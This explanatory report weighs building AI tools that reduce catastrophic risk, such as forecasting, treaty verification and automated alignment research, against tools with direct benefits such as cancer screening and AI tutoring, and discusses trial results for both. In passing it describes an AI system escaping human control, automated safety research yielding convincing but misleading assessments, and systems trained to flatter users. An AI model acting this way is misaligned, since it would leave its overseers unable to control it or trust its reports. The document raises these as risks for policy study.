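# Which AI capabilities to build first: reducing catastrophic risk or improving general welfare

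## What is being ranked, and why a ranking is needed

Some artificial intelligence (AI) tools could help societies foresee and avoid a catastrophe. Others make people healthier, better educated or richer, whether or not a catastrophe threatens. Governments, AI companies and charitable funders influence which tools arrive early, because they decide where money, computing power and skilled people go. The debate over which AI capabilities to build first grew out of an older discussion in philosophy and technology policy about whether societies can live more safely with dangerous inventions if protective ones arrive before them.

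Building one kind of tool first usually delays the other rather than ruling it out, so a lot depends on what the choice delays and by how long.

### Capabilities, applications and deployment

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as forecast events or design proteins. An AI application is a usable tool built on one or more capabilities, with its own data, interface and users. An application is deployed when an organisation puts it to work. For example, a model that can tell a tumour from healthy tissue in a set of test scans has a capability. To turn it into an application, a company has to connect the model to hospital image archives, decide how the result appears on a radiologist's screen and get any approval the regulator requires. Patients benefit only after deployment begins, when hospitals buy the product and radiologists act on what it flags.

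*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists what an AI application needs besides general progress in the field. It needs task-specific data, a way to grade how well a system does the task, and computing power. It often needs "scaffolding", the software around a model that divides a job into steps and gives the model tools. It may also have to overcome obstacles that have little to do with AI, such as a poor interface, an untrusted brand or an institution that is not ready to adopt it.

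People can rank capabilities or applications, and ranking applications usually allows finer distinctions. A company that trains a large general-purpose model advances many capabilities at once, wanted and unwanted. (An effect of one capability on others, or on the pace of AI as a whole, is usually called a spillover.) The same model can then support a forecasting service or a tutoring service, but somebody has to build each of them.

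### What is scarce

Suppose a laboratory has one cluster of chips and two projects, a forecasting tool and a screening tool, each of which needs the whole cluster for six months. If the laboratory builds the forecasting tool first, that tool is ready after six months and the screening tool after twelve. If it gives each project half the cluster, both are ready after twelve months, assuming that progress is proportional to computing power, which is only roughly true. The even split therefore delays the forecasting tool by six months without finishing the screening tool any sooner. A laboratory that doesn't rank its projects is still choosing when each tool will be ready, and in this simple case its schedule is worse than if it had built one tool first.

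Real inputs are not all as easy to reassign as the chips in that example. Money and computing power can go to almost any project. Researchers can change fields, but they lose time learning the new one. Training data can rarely be reused across fields. A hospital's labelled scans are useless for checking compliance with an arms treaty, so those two projects compete for the people and money needed to collect data, not for the data itself. Computing power may come to matter most. Forethought expects that as AI systems take over more research work, decisions about where to use computing power will increasingly determine how fast each application develops.

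Officials' attention is harder to measure. A ministry that spends a year on one AI programme has less time for another. Public interest in risk often prompts ministries to act, but it is unsteady. In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which public focus on a hard problem fades after the first crisis. In Fronteras Desk's *ASU Experts Weigh The Risks Of Innovation*, the science-policy specialist Daniel Sarewitz draws the lesson that people should think about risk while they innovate, instead of waiting for the next crisis.

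The total supply of these resources does grow. Forethought points out that money and talent are flowing into AI because the opportunities outnumber the people pursuing them, so a new project need not take all its staff from an existing one. This softens the trade-off but doesn't remove it, since chips and trained people are finite in any given month. The relevant measure is the counterfactual speed-up, meaning how much earlier a tool arrives because of an effort. Forethought's guess, based on judgement rather than measurement, is that the speed-up may be only weeks or months for tools that companies already want to sell, but could be many months or even years for tools with weaker commercial backing.

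The effects of a delay can also last longer than the delay itself. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg observes that technologies which arrive first often get a head start in investment, set the standards that later ones must meet, attract users who draw in others, and shape regulations. But he notes that some inventions, such as semaphore systems for long-range communication, go unused for a long time until somebody invests in them. In such cases, a modest effort might have brought the technology into use much earlier.

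At least one large funder supports both goals from one budget. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to the AI company OpenAI, has initially committed $25 billion to two programmes. One covers life sciences and curing diseases, and the other, "AI resilience", supports technical work to get the most benefit from AI at the least risk. OpenAI expects the foundation to invest at least $1 billion in one year across these two areas, work on jobs and the economy, and community programmes. Money spent on disease research can't also be spent on resilience, so the foundation has to decide how to divide it.

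### Existential risk, catastrophic risk and general welfare

Comparing the two goals requires a definition of catastrophe, and most of this literature starts from the one the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted dangers by scope, meaning how many people they reach, and by intensity, meaning how badly they affect each person. Personal dangers range from the endurable, such as a stolen car, to the terminal, such as a fatal crash. Local dangers range from a recession in one country, which is endurable, to genocide, which is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Bostrom called dangers that are both global and terminal existential risks, in which an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

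Extinction is therefore only one kind of existential disaster. Bostrom's definition also covers a permanent halt to technological development, even with billions of people alive, if humanity could not recover from it. He calls a world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years "endurable" because humanity could recover from either, though he adds that this does not make such a risk acceptable or minor. His later paper, *Existential Risk*, keeps the idea and refers to humanity's potential for "desirable" development, which makes it clearer that the definition depends on a view of which futures are worth having.

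*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom sets the bar for existential risk needlessly high, so that mass suffering on a planetary scale falls into a lesser category as long as humanity survives it. The objection is partly fair, because the word "existential" leaves out most of the disasters that people actually fear. The term "catastrophic risk" covers them. It means the chance of a disaster that kills or harms people on a very large scale, whether or not recovery is possible. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people without destroying civilisation would be catastrophic but not existential.

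Bostrom treats existential risks as probabilities, by which he means the best current subjective estimates. Before the first atomic test, physicists were somewhat concerned that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know it could not have, but Bostrom still counts this as an existential risk at the time because the people deciding did not know that. This makes it difficult to compare tools that reduce catastrophic risk with tools whose benefits can be counted, such as a screening programme that finds tumours, because nobody can count the catastrophes that were prevented.

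General welfare benefits are gains in health, education, income and quality of life that do not depend on averting a catastrophe. A risk-reducing tool is an AI application whose main expected value lies in making a catastrophe less likely or less severe, though it may also improve general welfare.

### Differential technological development

The idea that the order of inventions matters is older than modern AI. In the same 2002 paper, Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably ban a technology that has large commercial potential and needs neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies, such as ozone-destroying chemicals, but if the technology is a self-replicating machine that could destroy the biosphere, a single breach might be fatal. He thought people could still influence how fast different technologies develop and perhaps the order in which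 they arrive. He proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Bostrom called this differential technological development. Sandberg credits Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* with first setting out the idea, but the term appears in the 2002 paper, as Nielsen (2024) notes. In the book, Bostrom argues that even if someone will eventually build any feasible technology, whatever one funder does, timing could still matter, because a technology's effect depends on when it appears, who develops it and in what circumstances. The introductory essay *Differential technological development* quotes this argument at length.

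Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors, Sandberg among them, turned the idea into a proposal for people who govern research. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, start from clean energy, where governments advanced low-emission technologies in order to limit the harm from others. They suggest that funders look at a whole portfolio of technologies and ask which ones lower the risks of the rest. Their forum post introducing the paper, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, distinguishes the protective technologies by how they work:

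- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Sandberg's examples include carbon capture at fossil-fuel power plants and the locks that the United States began to fit to nuclear weapons in the 1960s.
- Defensive technologies lower the risk and leave the risky technology as it is. A vaccine against an engineered virus fits the definition well. Sandberg's own example is the seat belt, which is less clean, since the belt is part of the car.
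- Substitute technologies deliver a similar benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

The scheme only works if people can tell in advance what kind of technology each one is, and can then change when it is developed. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are "sometimes viable", which is a modest claim and probably right. Sandberg gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used his book to design stealth bombers. Sandberg thinks prediction is hardest for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are a complicated mixture of good and bad. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the proposal, renames it but keeps the distinction between safety, defensive and substitute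 technologies.

None of this settles how to rank a protective tool against one that is simply good for people. Bostrom's word "especially" puts protective technologies ahead of other beneficial ones, but his definition does not specify how far ahead. Sandbrink and his co-authors focus on technologies that change each other's risks, which a tool that detects cancer mostly does not do.

### A sort for AI, and four tools to try it on

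Differential AI development applies the same idea to AI capabilities and applications. The philosopher William MacAskill set out a version of it in early 2026 in *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a short Forethought note that he described as closer to work in progress than to a finished paper. He discussed proposals to place all of the most advanced AI development under one international project, and favored a narrower restriction.

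MacAskill divides AI capabilities into three groups. Some pose major risks, such as the ability to give instructions for making a biological weapon. Some are generally beneficial, such as cancer screening. The third group actively helps with the risks posed by other capabilities, and includes forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, finding agreements that leave all parties better off, and rapid teaching for decision-makers. He would limit the risky capabilities, permit the beneficial ones and encourage those that help with risks, which already ranks the third group above the second.

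MacAskill uses "helpful" narrowly here, to mean helping governments, companies and the wider society respond to the risks of rapid AI progress. On a strict reading, an AI system that tracked asteroids would not qualify, even though it would reduce an existential risk. The risk-reducing tools defined above are a broader group.

Four examples show how the sort works. A cancer-screening model, which flags likely tumours in medical images, is generally beneficial. A public forecasting system, which publishes probabilities for future events, belongs with the capabilities that help against other risks. It is a foresight tool, an application that helps people see what is true or likely to happen. A treaty-verification tool, which checks whether a government or company is keeping an agreement without revealing its secrets to the other side, belongs in the same group. It is a coordination tool, an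 application that helps parties find, make, monitor or keep agreements. A protein-design model, which proposes new proteins with a chosen function, is hard to place because the same capability could contribute to a cancer drug, a pandemic vaccine or a toxin.

That last difficulty is called dual use, meaning that one tool can serve both helpful and harmful ends. If a development strengthened attack and defence equally, Bostrom called it neutral from a security point of view, unless it was made by a country one regards as responsible. He noted that such developments may still help against natural hazards or bring benefits unrelated to security. The name "protein design" is not enough to determine whether the capability is neutral in this sense, because that depends on who gets the model and which uses come first.

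People choosing among such tools tend to take one of three positions. Some would build risk-reducing tools first and accept slower gains in health, education and income. Others would put direct benefits first and devote a smaller share of the effort to protection against catastrophe. A third group thinks the tools worth building are largely the same for both goals.

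## The case for building risk-reducing tools first

*AI Tools for Existential Security*, by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt (Forethought, March 2025), presents the most developed argument for this position. They regard rapid AI progress as the greatest driver of existential risk today and think some AI applications could help people get through it. The argument also requires that funders and developers can make those applications arrive earlier than they otherwise would, and that a small gain in time is worth having. Anyone who rejects one of these claims loses most of the reason to build a forecasting system before a cancer-screening model.

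### What the tools would do

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt sort the applications into three clusters that match the steps of dealing with a danger. People have to see the danger and work out what might help, agree on a response, and then carry it out.

Epistemic applications, such as forecasting systems, fact-checkers and tools for philosophical questions, help people recognise catastrophic risks. The philosophical tools matter because people could make a catastrophic moral mistake without noticing it. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) include "community notes for everything", which would add context to misleading content anywhere on the internet, and a tool that highlights persuasive but misleading sentences. If AI systems start to improve AI research themselves, progress could become extremely fast, in what is called an intelligence explosion. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the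 intelligence explosion* argues that AI advisers with sound judgement might recognise an uncontrolled explosion as dangerous and advise people against it.

Coordination-enabling applications are for groups whose members would all gain from an agreement but can't reach one. In a podcast interview about the paper, Vaintrob sketched how automated negotiation might work. Human negotiators usually get through only a few rounds of formal proposals, and often limit the number of parties, because each round takes so much time. Instead, each party could give an AI delegate its preferences and limits on what to disclose. The delegates could try out a huge number of proposals and bring the best one back for the humans to accept or refuse. This cluster also includes treaty verification and "structured transparency", monitoring that would reveal whether someone is building a weapon without exposing everything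 else they do. Forethought warns that some coordination tools could also help a small group seize power or make threats.

Risk-targeted applications each deal with one known danger. The paper's examples are automated research into AI safety, better information security (so that powerful models don't leak) and systems that watch for pandemic pathogens. Vaintrob calls this the "cop-out" cluster because it includes anything that would help people already working on a specific risk. The argument that these applications reduce risk is also the easiest to follow. If a screening system stops someone from ordering the DNA of a pandemic virus, very little has to go right afterwards. A fact-checker, by contrast, lowers existential risk only if the right officials use it, believe it, and would otherwise have made a disastrous mistake.

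The clusters don't have a sharp boundary. Forethought concedes that AI for growing more food might lower existential risk, if hunger makes war more likely and war makes an existential catastrophe more likely. Almost any useful tool would qualify if enough steps like these were allowed. The clusters are best read as a guess about which tools would reduce risk in only a few steps.

MacAskill proposes a similar list for a different reason. In his Forethought note, he says he would encourage capabilities such as forecasting and ethical deliberation, which he calls "artificial wisdom". He expects AI and other technology to advance rapidly while human thinking does not speed up much, so he wants tools that let decision-makers keep up for longer. Ideally, AI would far exceed human ability in these narrow fields, as it already does in chess and Go, before anyone builds more general or more dangerous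 systems. He adds that a country can benefit when its rivals have these tools too, because an AI system can find treaties that help both sides.

The comparison with chess is a bit too optimistic. A program can learn chess or Go by playing millions of games against itself, because the rules determine who won. Forecasting has something like a score, since events eventually show who was right. Ethical deliberation has no such score, and good policy advice mostly doesn't either.

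### What brings a tool forward

Vaintrob describes a four-stage pipeline: a model with some underlying ability, a system that performs a particular task well, an application that people can download, and people using it. She thinks useful ability often exists months before anyone turns it into a usable product. Forethought proposes four ways to close that gap.

Building these tools starts with data and evaluation. A dataset of known mistakes could help developers build a tool that catches bad decisions. A benchmark, or standard test, for negotiation tools would give developers a target and could let a system learn automatically. Forecasting is hard to test, because a model trained on news about an election can't be evaluated by asking it to predict the result. Vaintrob suggests using time-stamped records of obscure events, such as developments in a tiny city, that the model is unlikely to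 have encountered elsewhere.

Developers can also improve a model's performance on a specific task by building better scaffolding, the software around the model, and by giving the model extra training for that task. Vaintrob recalls a paper by the research group Epoch, from about late 2023, which found that such improvements could match a 5- to 30-fold increase in the computing power used to train the underlying model. She was quoting from memory, and the models of that period are long out of date, so the range is only a rough guide to how large the effect can be.

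The third lever is the allocation of computing power, which may matter even more now than in 2025. James Tillman, writing for Forethought in November 2026, argues that some recent models keep getting better results as users give them more computing power per task, even well beyond the amount used per task in training. He expects the effect to be strongest where partial progress is easy to recognise, as in mathematics or computer security. A tool that finds software flaws would then gain more from extra computing power than a tool for diplomats.

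The last lever is removing barriers to adoption that lie outside AI. Vaintrob mentions these barriers several times. When her interviewer asked what people might later regret not starting sooner, she pointed to slow-moving institutions, because building interest or changing how they work takes so long.

*Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, Zershaaneh Qureshi's September 2025 profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives an example of how long adoption can take. Researchers had proved the technology behind the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020. A lag that long gives people time to act, but it is less clear that a few extra funders or engineers could have removed it, since making a vaccine takes much more than the basic technique.

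Governments could fund several of these measures. MacAskill's Forethought note lists grants or subsidies for companies that produce helpful capabilities, prizes, and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to pay a set amount for access to AI with certain capabilities once it has been built. Governments could also build the tools themselves as part of an international project. Unlike grants, which fund the work itself, prizes and advance commitments pay for results, so they need an agreed way to tell whether a tool has met the standard. MacAskill suggests technical benchmarks, which should work for forecasting, but a government would probably have to rely on grants for ethical deliberation.

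Prizes in this area have sometimes been very small. Manifund, a funding platform, and the AI company Elicit ran a hackathon on AI tools for truth-seeking, where about 40 people took part and three winners shared $10,000. Such an event can turn up ideas and people, but it is a much smaller commitment than a government's promise to buy a finished system.

### Why a few months could matter

Forethought gives two reasons why a small speed-up could be worth a lot. One is that a month brings more change when AI is improving quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. David Demitri Africa puts the recent doubling time for that length at about 129 days. At that pace, it almost doubles in four months. On the older trend, where it doubled roughly every seven months, it grows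 by about half in the same period. A tool that runs four months behind the best models is therefore using noticeably weaker AI.

The pace may increase further. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, predicts much faster gains within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking only for himself.

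The other reason is that speeding up a defence can make it arrive before the danger it protects against. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in month 24 and the defence against it in month 27, leaving three months without protection. If somebody speeds up the defence by four months, it arrives in month 23, before the danger. Speeding up a cancer-screening model by the same amount gives patients four more months of screening.

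The table illustrates this with made-up numbers. In it, the defence works perfectly once it arrives, and the screening model saves 1,000 lives a month. In one version, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe at the moment the danger arrives, unless the defence is already there. In the other, the risk is 1% for each month without a defence.

| Speed-up | Defence arrives | Months without a defence | Chance of catastrophe, if all the risk comes on arrival | Chance of catastrophe, at 1% a month | Extra lives saved by screening |
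|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 27 | 3 | 10% | About 3% | 0 |
| 2 months | Month 25 | 1 | 10% | 1% | 2,000 |
| 4 months | Month 23 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 4,000 |
| 6 months | Month 21 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 6,000 |

When the risk builds up month by month, the gain from screening is proportional to the speed-up. When all the risk comes on arrival, speeding up the defence by two months achieves nothing, speeding it up by four removes the whole risk, and two more months add nothing. This fits a danger that can do permanent harm almost at once, such as an AI system that escapes human control when its developer first switches it on. The monthly version seems closer to the truth for a danger that takes time to exploit, because a terrorist group, for example, still has to learn the method, buy equipment and avoid the police. Even a two-month speed-up then helps, and the gain grows steadily until the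 defence is ready by the time the danger arrives.

In practice, nobody knows the dates. Suppose the danger could arrive anywhere from 12 months before the defence to 12 months after it, with each gap equally likely. Speeding up the defence by four months changes the order only if the danger would otherwise have arrived less than four months ahead of it. The probability of that is 4 in 24, or one in six. If there is a 10% chance of catastrophe when the danger arrives first, the four-month speed-up cuts the expected risk by about 1.7 percentage points, and a two-month speed-up cuts it by about 0.8 points. So when the dates are this uncertain, the expected gain is roughly proportional to the speed-up. If the range is five years either way, a four-month speed-up cuts the risk by only a third of a percentage point.

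If a funder doesn't know when the danger will arrive, the argument depends much more on the size of the avoided loss than on the size of the reduction in risk. Reducing the risk by a third of a percentage point could still outweigh a great many lives saved by screening, depending on how much welfare such a small reduction is worth.

Speeding up work on a defence may also fail to get it in place before the danger. If the same work brings the danger forward by four months, the defence still arrives three months after it. A defence that is ready in month 23 but unused until month 30 also comes too late, so the case for building defences first includes work on the interfaces and institutions needed to use them.

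Delaying the danger to month 28 would work just as well in the example. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) acknowledge that slowing risky developments should be part of the effort but favour speeding up protective ones. Anyone can build a helpful tool without first persuading everyone else, but if a company gives up a profitable technology, a competitor may develop it instead. Slowing development also deprives people of its benefits. Vaintrob says it would be "really sad" to miss out on medical research because of worries about engineered viruses. Christiano gives more weight to delay and thinks the world should probably slow AI development now. The two approaches are compatible, and someone who doubts that slowing down is politically possible has more reason to work on tools.

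### Whether companies would build the tools anyway

The premise about speed-up is the easiest to attack, because so much money is already going into AI. Forethought considers several versions of this objection. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. If a charity pays for a tool, a company may drop its own plans to build the same thing, so the charity has gained little. Automation may soon make the work so easy that anyone could repeat it in an afternoon. A new generation of models may also make the tool irrelevant, as deep learning did to earlier translation software.

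The main reply is to look for tools that companies neglect. Commercial demand varies a lot among the examples from earlier in the report. Hospitals will pay for cancer screening. Traders will pay for forecasts, but 80,000 Hours notes that companies face much less commercial pressure to predict things that don't affect profits, or to build tools for reasoning about ethics. A treaty-verification tool has hardly any customers until governments want the treaty. Vaintrob expects the gaps to be largest where a tool provides a public good or where its users, such as government officials, have little money to spend on technology.

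Computer security is also on Forethought's list, but the case for it is harder to make. Vaintrob's interviewer doubted that outsiders could add much when AI companies would readily spend billions on protecting themselves. Vaintrob answered that governments are clearly underinvesting, and that some biology companies probably are too. Her answer is reasonable, but it makes the opportunity less about inventing security tools and more about getting particular organisations to use them.

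This points to a problem with the whole reply. Companies often neglect a tool because nobody will pay for it, and people who won't pay for a tool may not use it either. So the tools whose development could be sped up the most may also be the least likely to be adopted. Vaintrob suggests starting with specific decision-makers who want help and building for them, which seems right but will be slow.

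The other reply concerns timing. Forethought accepts that large and lasting speed-ups are hard to achieve, but argues that a temporary one can still be worthwhile if it coincides with a critical period, and that companies might take a year or two to adjust to a charity's investment. Vaintrob imagines a boost that lasts only from one generation of OpenAI's GPT models to the next. A forecasting system that is a year ahead of its rivals during months 1 to 12 won't help with a decision that officials face in month 24, unless part of the advantage carries over. Some of it might, because an early tool can attract investors, train people or generate data for its successor. Forethought therefore prefers good datasets to scaffolding that fits one model, because the data will probably still be useful when the technology changes.

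Companies may also solve problems that matter for safety too late. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, and it is hard to automate partly because its results are hard to check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, expects businesses to put a lot of effort into solving such problems because other kinds of automated research face similar ones. But the solutions might come only after an intelligence explosion is well under way, when little time remains for alignment.

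Vaintrob's closest thing to a track record for deliberately speeding up technology is clean energy, where she understands that such efforts have had a lot of success. Determined people could plausibly bring a neglected tool forward by several months. It is much less certain that they could do so for the tools that matter most, at the time when they matter.

### When AI does the research

Forethought's 2026 essay *AI for AI for Epistemics* updates the argument for a period in which AI systems do more of the development work. In 2024, the main obstacle to better epistemic tools was the quality of the models. By 2026, Forethought thought that several useful tools could already be built to a high standard and that nobody had put in the effort. As AI takes over research and programming, computing power can replace human effort, and anyone willing to use enough of it could build strong tools quickly.

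This both helps and hurts the case for early work. If a large computing budget will soon produce in weeks what a team now produces in a year, much of today's engineering will have been wasted. Forethought answers that the order in which capabilities arrive may matter a great deal when progress is fast, so people should invest before the tools become trivially easy to build. It also recommends work that extra AI labour won't speed up as much, such as collecting human judgements about what wise decisions look like, and persuading AI companies, governments and large charities to set aside computing power for these tools when the time comes.

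Two obstacles would remain even with unlimited engineering. The first is trust. People tend to adopt tools they trust and to trust tools that many others have adopted, so a mediocre early product could keep its lead over better ones. The second is the lack of what Forethought calls ground truth, a reliable signal of whether an answer is good. Without it, developers may train a system to give answers that satisfy people rather than correct ones, without anyone noticing. One commenter on *AI for AI for Epistemics* expects wider commercial use to help by rewarding systems that are correct over systems that flatter their users, but worries that better reasoning would also make AI more capable in general, perhaps as much as it improved judgement.

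Ground truth matters most for automated alignment research, which is arguably the most important defence on Forethought's list. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes between running experiments, conceptual work on what researchers should aim for and how to measure it, and directly making a particular system more aligned. He finds that experiments most obviously suit AI's current abilities. Conceptual work depends heavily on judgement, and Forethought is most worried about misleading tools there.

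A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that research that makes AI more powerful could be inherently easier to automate than research that makes it safe. Developers can check progress in capabilities against fairly objective measures, such as revenue, and can try again after a failure. They can evaluate alignment only through human judgement, which may be wrong. If the commenter is right, a few months of extra effort on safety research may not be enough to get it automated first.

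A defence can also seem to have arrived when it hasn't. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that automated research could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments, even if the AI agents doing it don't intend to sabotage it. In the earlier example, everyone would believe the defence was in place in month 23, but it wouldn't work. Developers might then release a system they would otherwise have held back, so the apparent early arrival would have made things worse. The ordering argument is stronger for defences that people can test, such as screening DNA orders, than for those whose success is a matter of opinion.

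### How much effort the tools deserve

Forethought suggested in 2025 that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should already be focusing on these applications, and that more than half could reasonably do so later. Vaintrob has called the 30% "a loose number" and guessed that it would mean about five times as many people as were focusing on them at the time.

80,000 Hours is more cautious because the field is young, there are few jobs, nobody is sure which projects will be useful, and some could do harm. It rates the work "sometimes recommended" and would like to see a few hundred particularly thoughtful and entrepreneurial people take it up. It says that Forethought is more optimistic and may be right.

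The two figures are closer than they sound. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports an estimate that about 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic AI risk when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and six times as many by 2025. Thirty per cent of 600 is 180 people, which is fewer than "a few hundred". The existential-risk field is larger because it also includes people who work on pandemics, nuclear weapons and policy, but 30% of it would exceed 300 people only if the field had more than 1,000 members.

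The organisations also count different work. Forethought includes people who stay in AI safety or biosecurity and start automating their current work, while the 80,000 Hours profile covers only epistemic and coordination tools. Their main difference is how confident they are that newcomers would find something useful to do.

Vaintrob and 80,000 Hours largely agree on health and education. Vaintrob says that AI for medicine or for tutoring children is probably quite beneficial, but she leaves both out because she is asking how to prepare for existential challenges in the near future. 80,000 Hours ranks these tools lower because companies already have stronger incentives to build them, so an extra person makes less difference, and because they seem less able to help the world avoid an existential catastrophe. It adds that they "at least seem robustly beneficial", which it does not claim for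 every tool it ranks higher. The lower ranking applies only to the tools, since 80,000 Hours' list of pressing problems places global health itself among the "core problems" and AI-enhanced decision making among the "emerging priorities".

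## The case for putting direct benefits first

People who would put direct benefits first doubt that companies will build every health and education tool that matters. They also think ranking these tools below risk-reducing ones gives too little weight to people who are ill, or can't read, today. They can accept that protection against catastrophe deserves some effort, but they think most additional money, chips and researchers should go to direct benefits.

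### What a delay costs

Suppose a treatment saves 50,000 people a year once everyone who needs it can get it. As in the earlier screening example, the number of additional deaths is proportional to the delay, so a one-year delay leads to 50,000 more deaths and a six-month delay leads to 25,000.

Slow adoption doesn't reduce the number of lives lost to a delay. Suppose hospitals take ten years to adopt the treatment fully, and each year it saves 5,000 more people than the year before. A one-year delay then leads to about 5,000 more deaths a year for ten years, which is 50,000 again. The total falls only if a better treatment replaces this one before adoption is complete. If that happens after six years, when the treatment is saving 30,000 people a year, the one-year delay leads to a little under 30,000 more deaths.

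A decision should be judged by the delay it causes. A charity that moves five engineers from a cancer tool to a forecasting tool may delay the cancer tool by two weeks. If the tool would save 50,000 lives a year, that delay would lead to about 1,900 more deaths. If a company hires replacements at once, the move would cause no additional deaths.

The best-known optimistic account of how much good AI would do is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. It describes what might follow the arrival of "powerful AI", which Amodei imagined as millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each able to work alone for days or weeks. He guessed that they would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

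Amodei reasoned that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of people make them, often long after they became possible. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He therefore thought more talent might raise the rate of discovery tenfold, but doubted a hundredfold increase because experiments on cells and animals take time and some depend on the results of others. From the tenfold figure he projected cures or prevention for nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths, and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

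The CRISPR example is good evidence that research could go faster, but it doesn't show how much faster, and Amodei says he had no rigorous method for compiling his list. The argument from delay doesn't depend on a tenfold gain, though. By his figures, cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. If that continues, a group that now loses 1,000 people a year to cancer would lose about 820 a year in ten years. If AI doubled the rate of decline, the group would lose about 665 a year.

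Amodei has experienced the harm of delay himself. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years afterwards.

### Results that people can check

The second argument is that people can measure direct benefits and correct mistakes. Suppose a funder has $100 million and ten possible projects, three of which will work. If it can't tell which ones, it may divide the money equally, so $30 million goes to projects that work. If it can first run a reliable $1 million pilot of each, it can spend the remaining $90 million on the three that work, which then receive $93 million including their pilots.

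*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, an unusually large Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, a commercial program scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

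The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. The researchers tested whether AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
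| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed the test. But the range also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer of them. That matches the counts, 82 with AI and 93 without, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

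The difference in sensitivity is less likely to be chance, but it is harder to interpret. The published figures imply that screening found roughly 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the AI group over the next two years. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have surfaced later than that, or never. Two years of follow-up can't distinguish cancers whose early detection can save a life from those that would never have caused harm and were treated needlessly. The clearest gain is in radiologists' time. Lund University reports 44% less reading work, and the trial found no sign that this led to more missed cancers. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography had reported results at that point.

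Education has trials too, including some in poorer countries. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a World Bank trial of an after-school English programme in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. The researchers invited all first-year senior secondary pupils and chose participants by lottery from the roughly half who were interested. Over six weeks in mid-2024, the programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions in which pairs of pupils shared a computer and worked with Microsoft Copilot, then powered by GPT-4. Teachers supplied the opening prompts and kept pupils on task. According to Vota (2025), 800 pupils attended.

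Pupils who won a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test, which covered English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. A gain of that size would move an average pupil to about the 62nd percentile. The gain was 0.23 in English alone, and 0.21 on the regular end-of-year English exam, which covered far more than the programme had taught. That exam result suggests the pupils hadn't just learned to do well on the researchers' own test.

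The World Bank team equates these gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. That implies pupils normally gain only about 0.15 standard deviations a year, so the figure is large partly because they usually learn little in class. The trial tested the whole programme, including up to 18 extra hours of English and a teacher in the room, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the AI. I would put little weight on the team's projection of a 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviation gain over a full school year, because it assumes that pupils would keep learning as fast as they did in six weeks.

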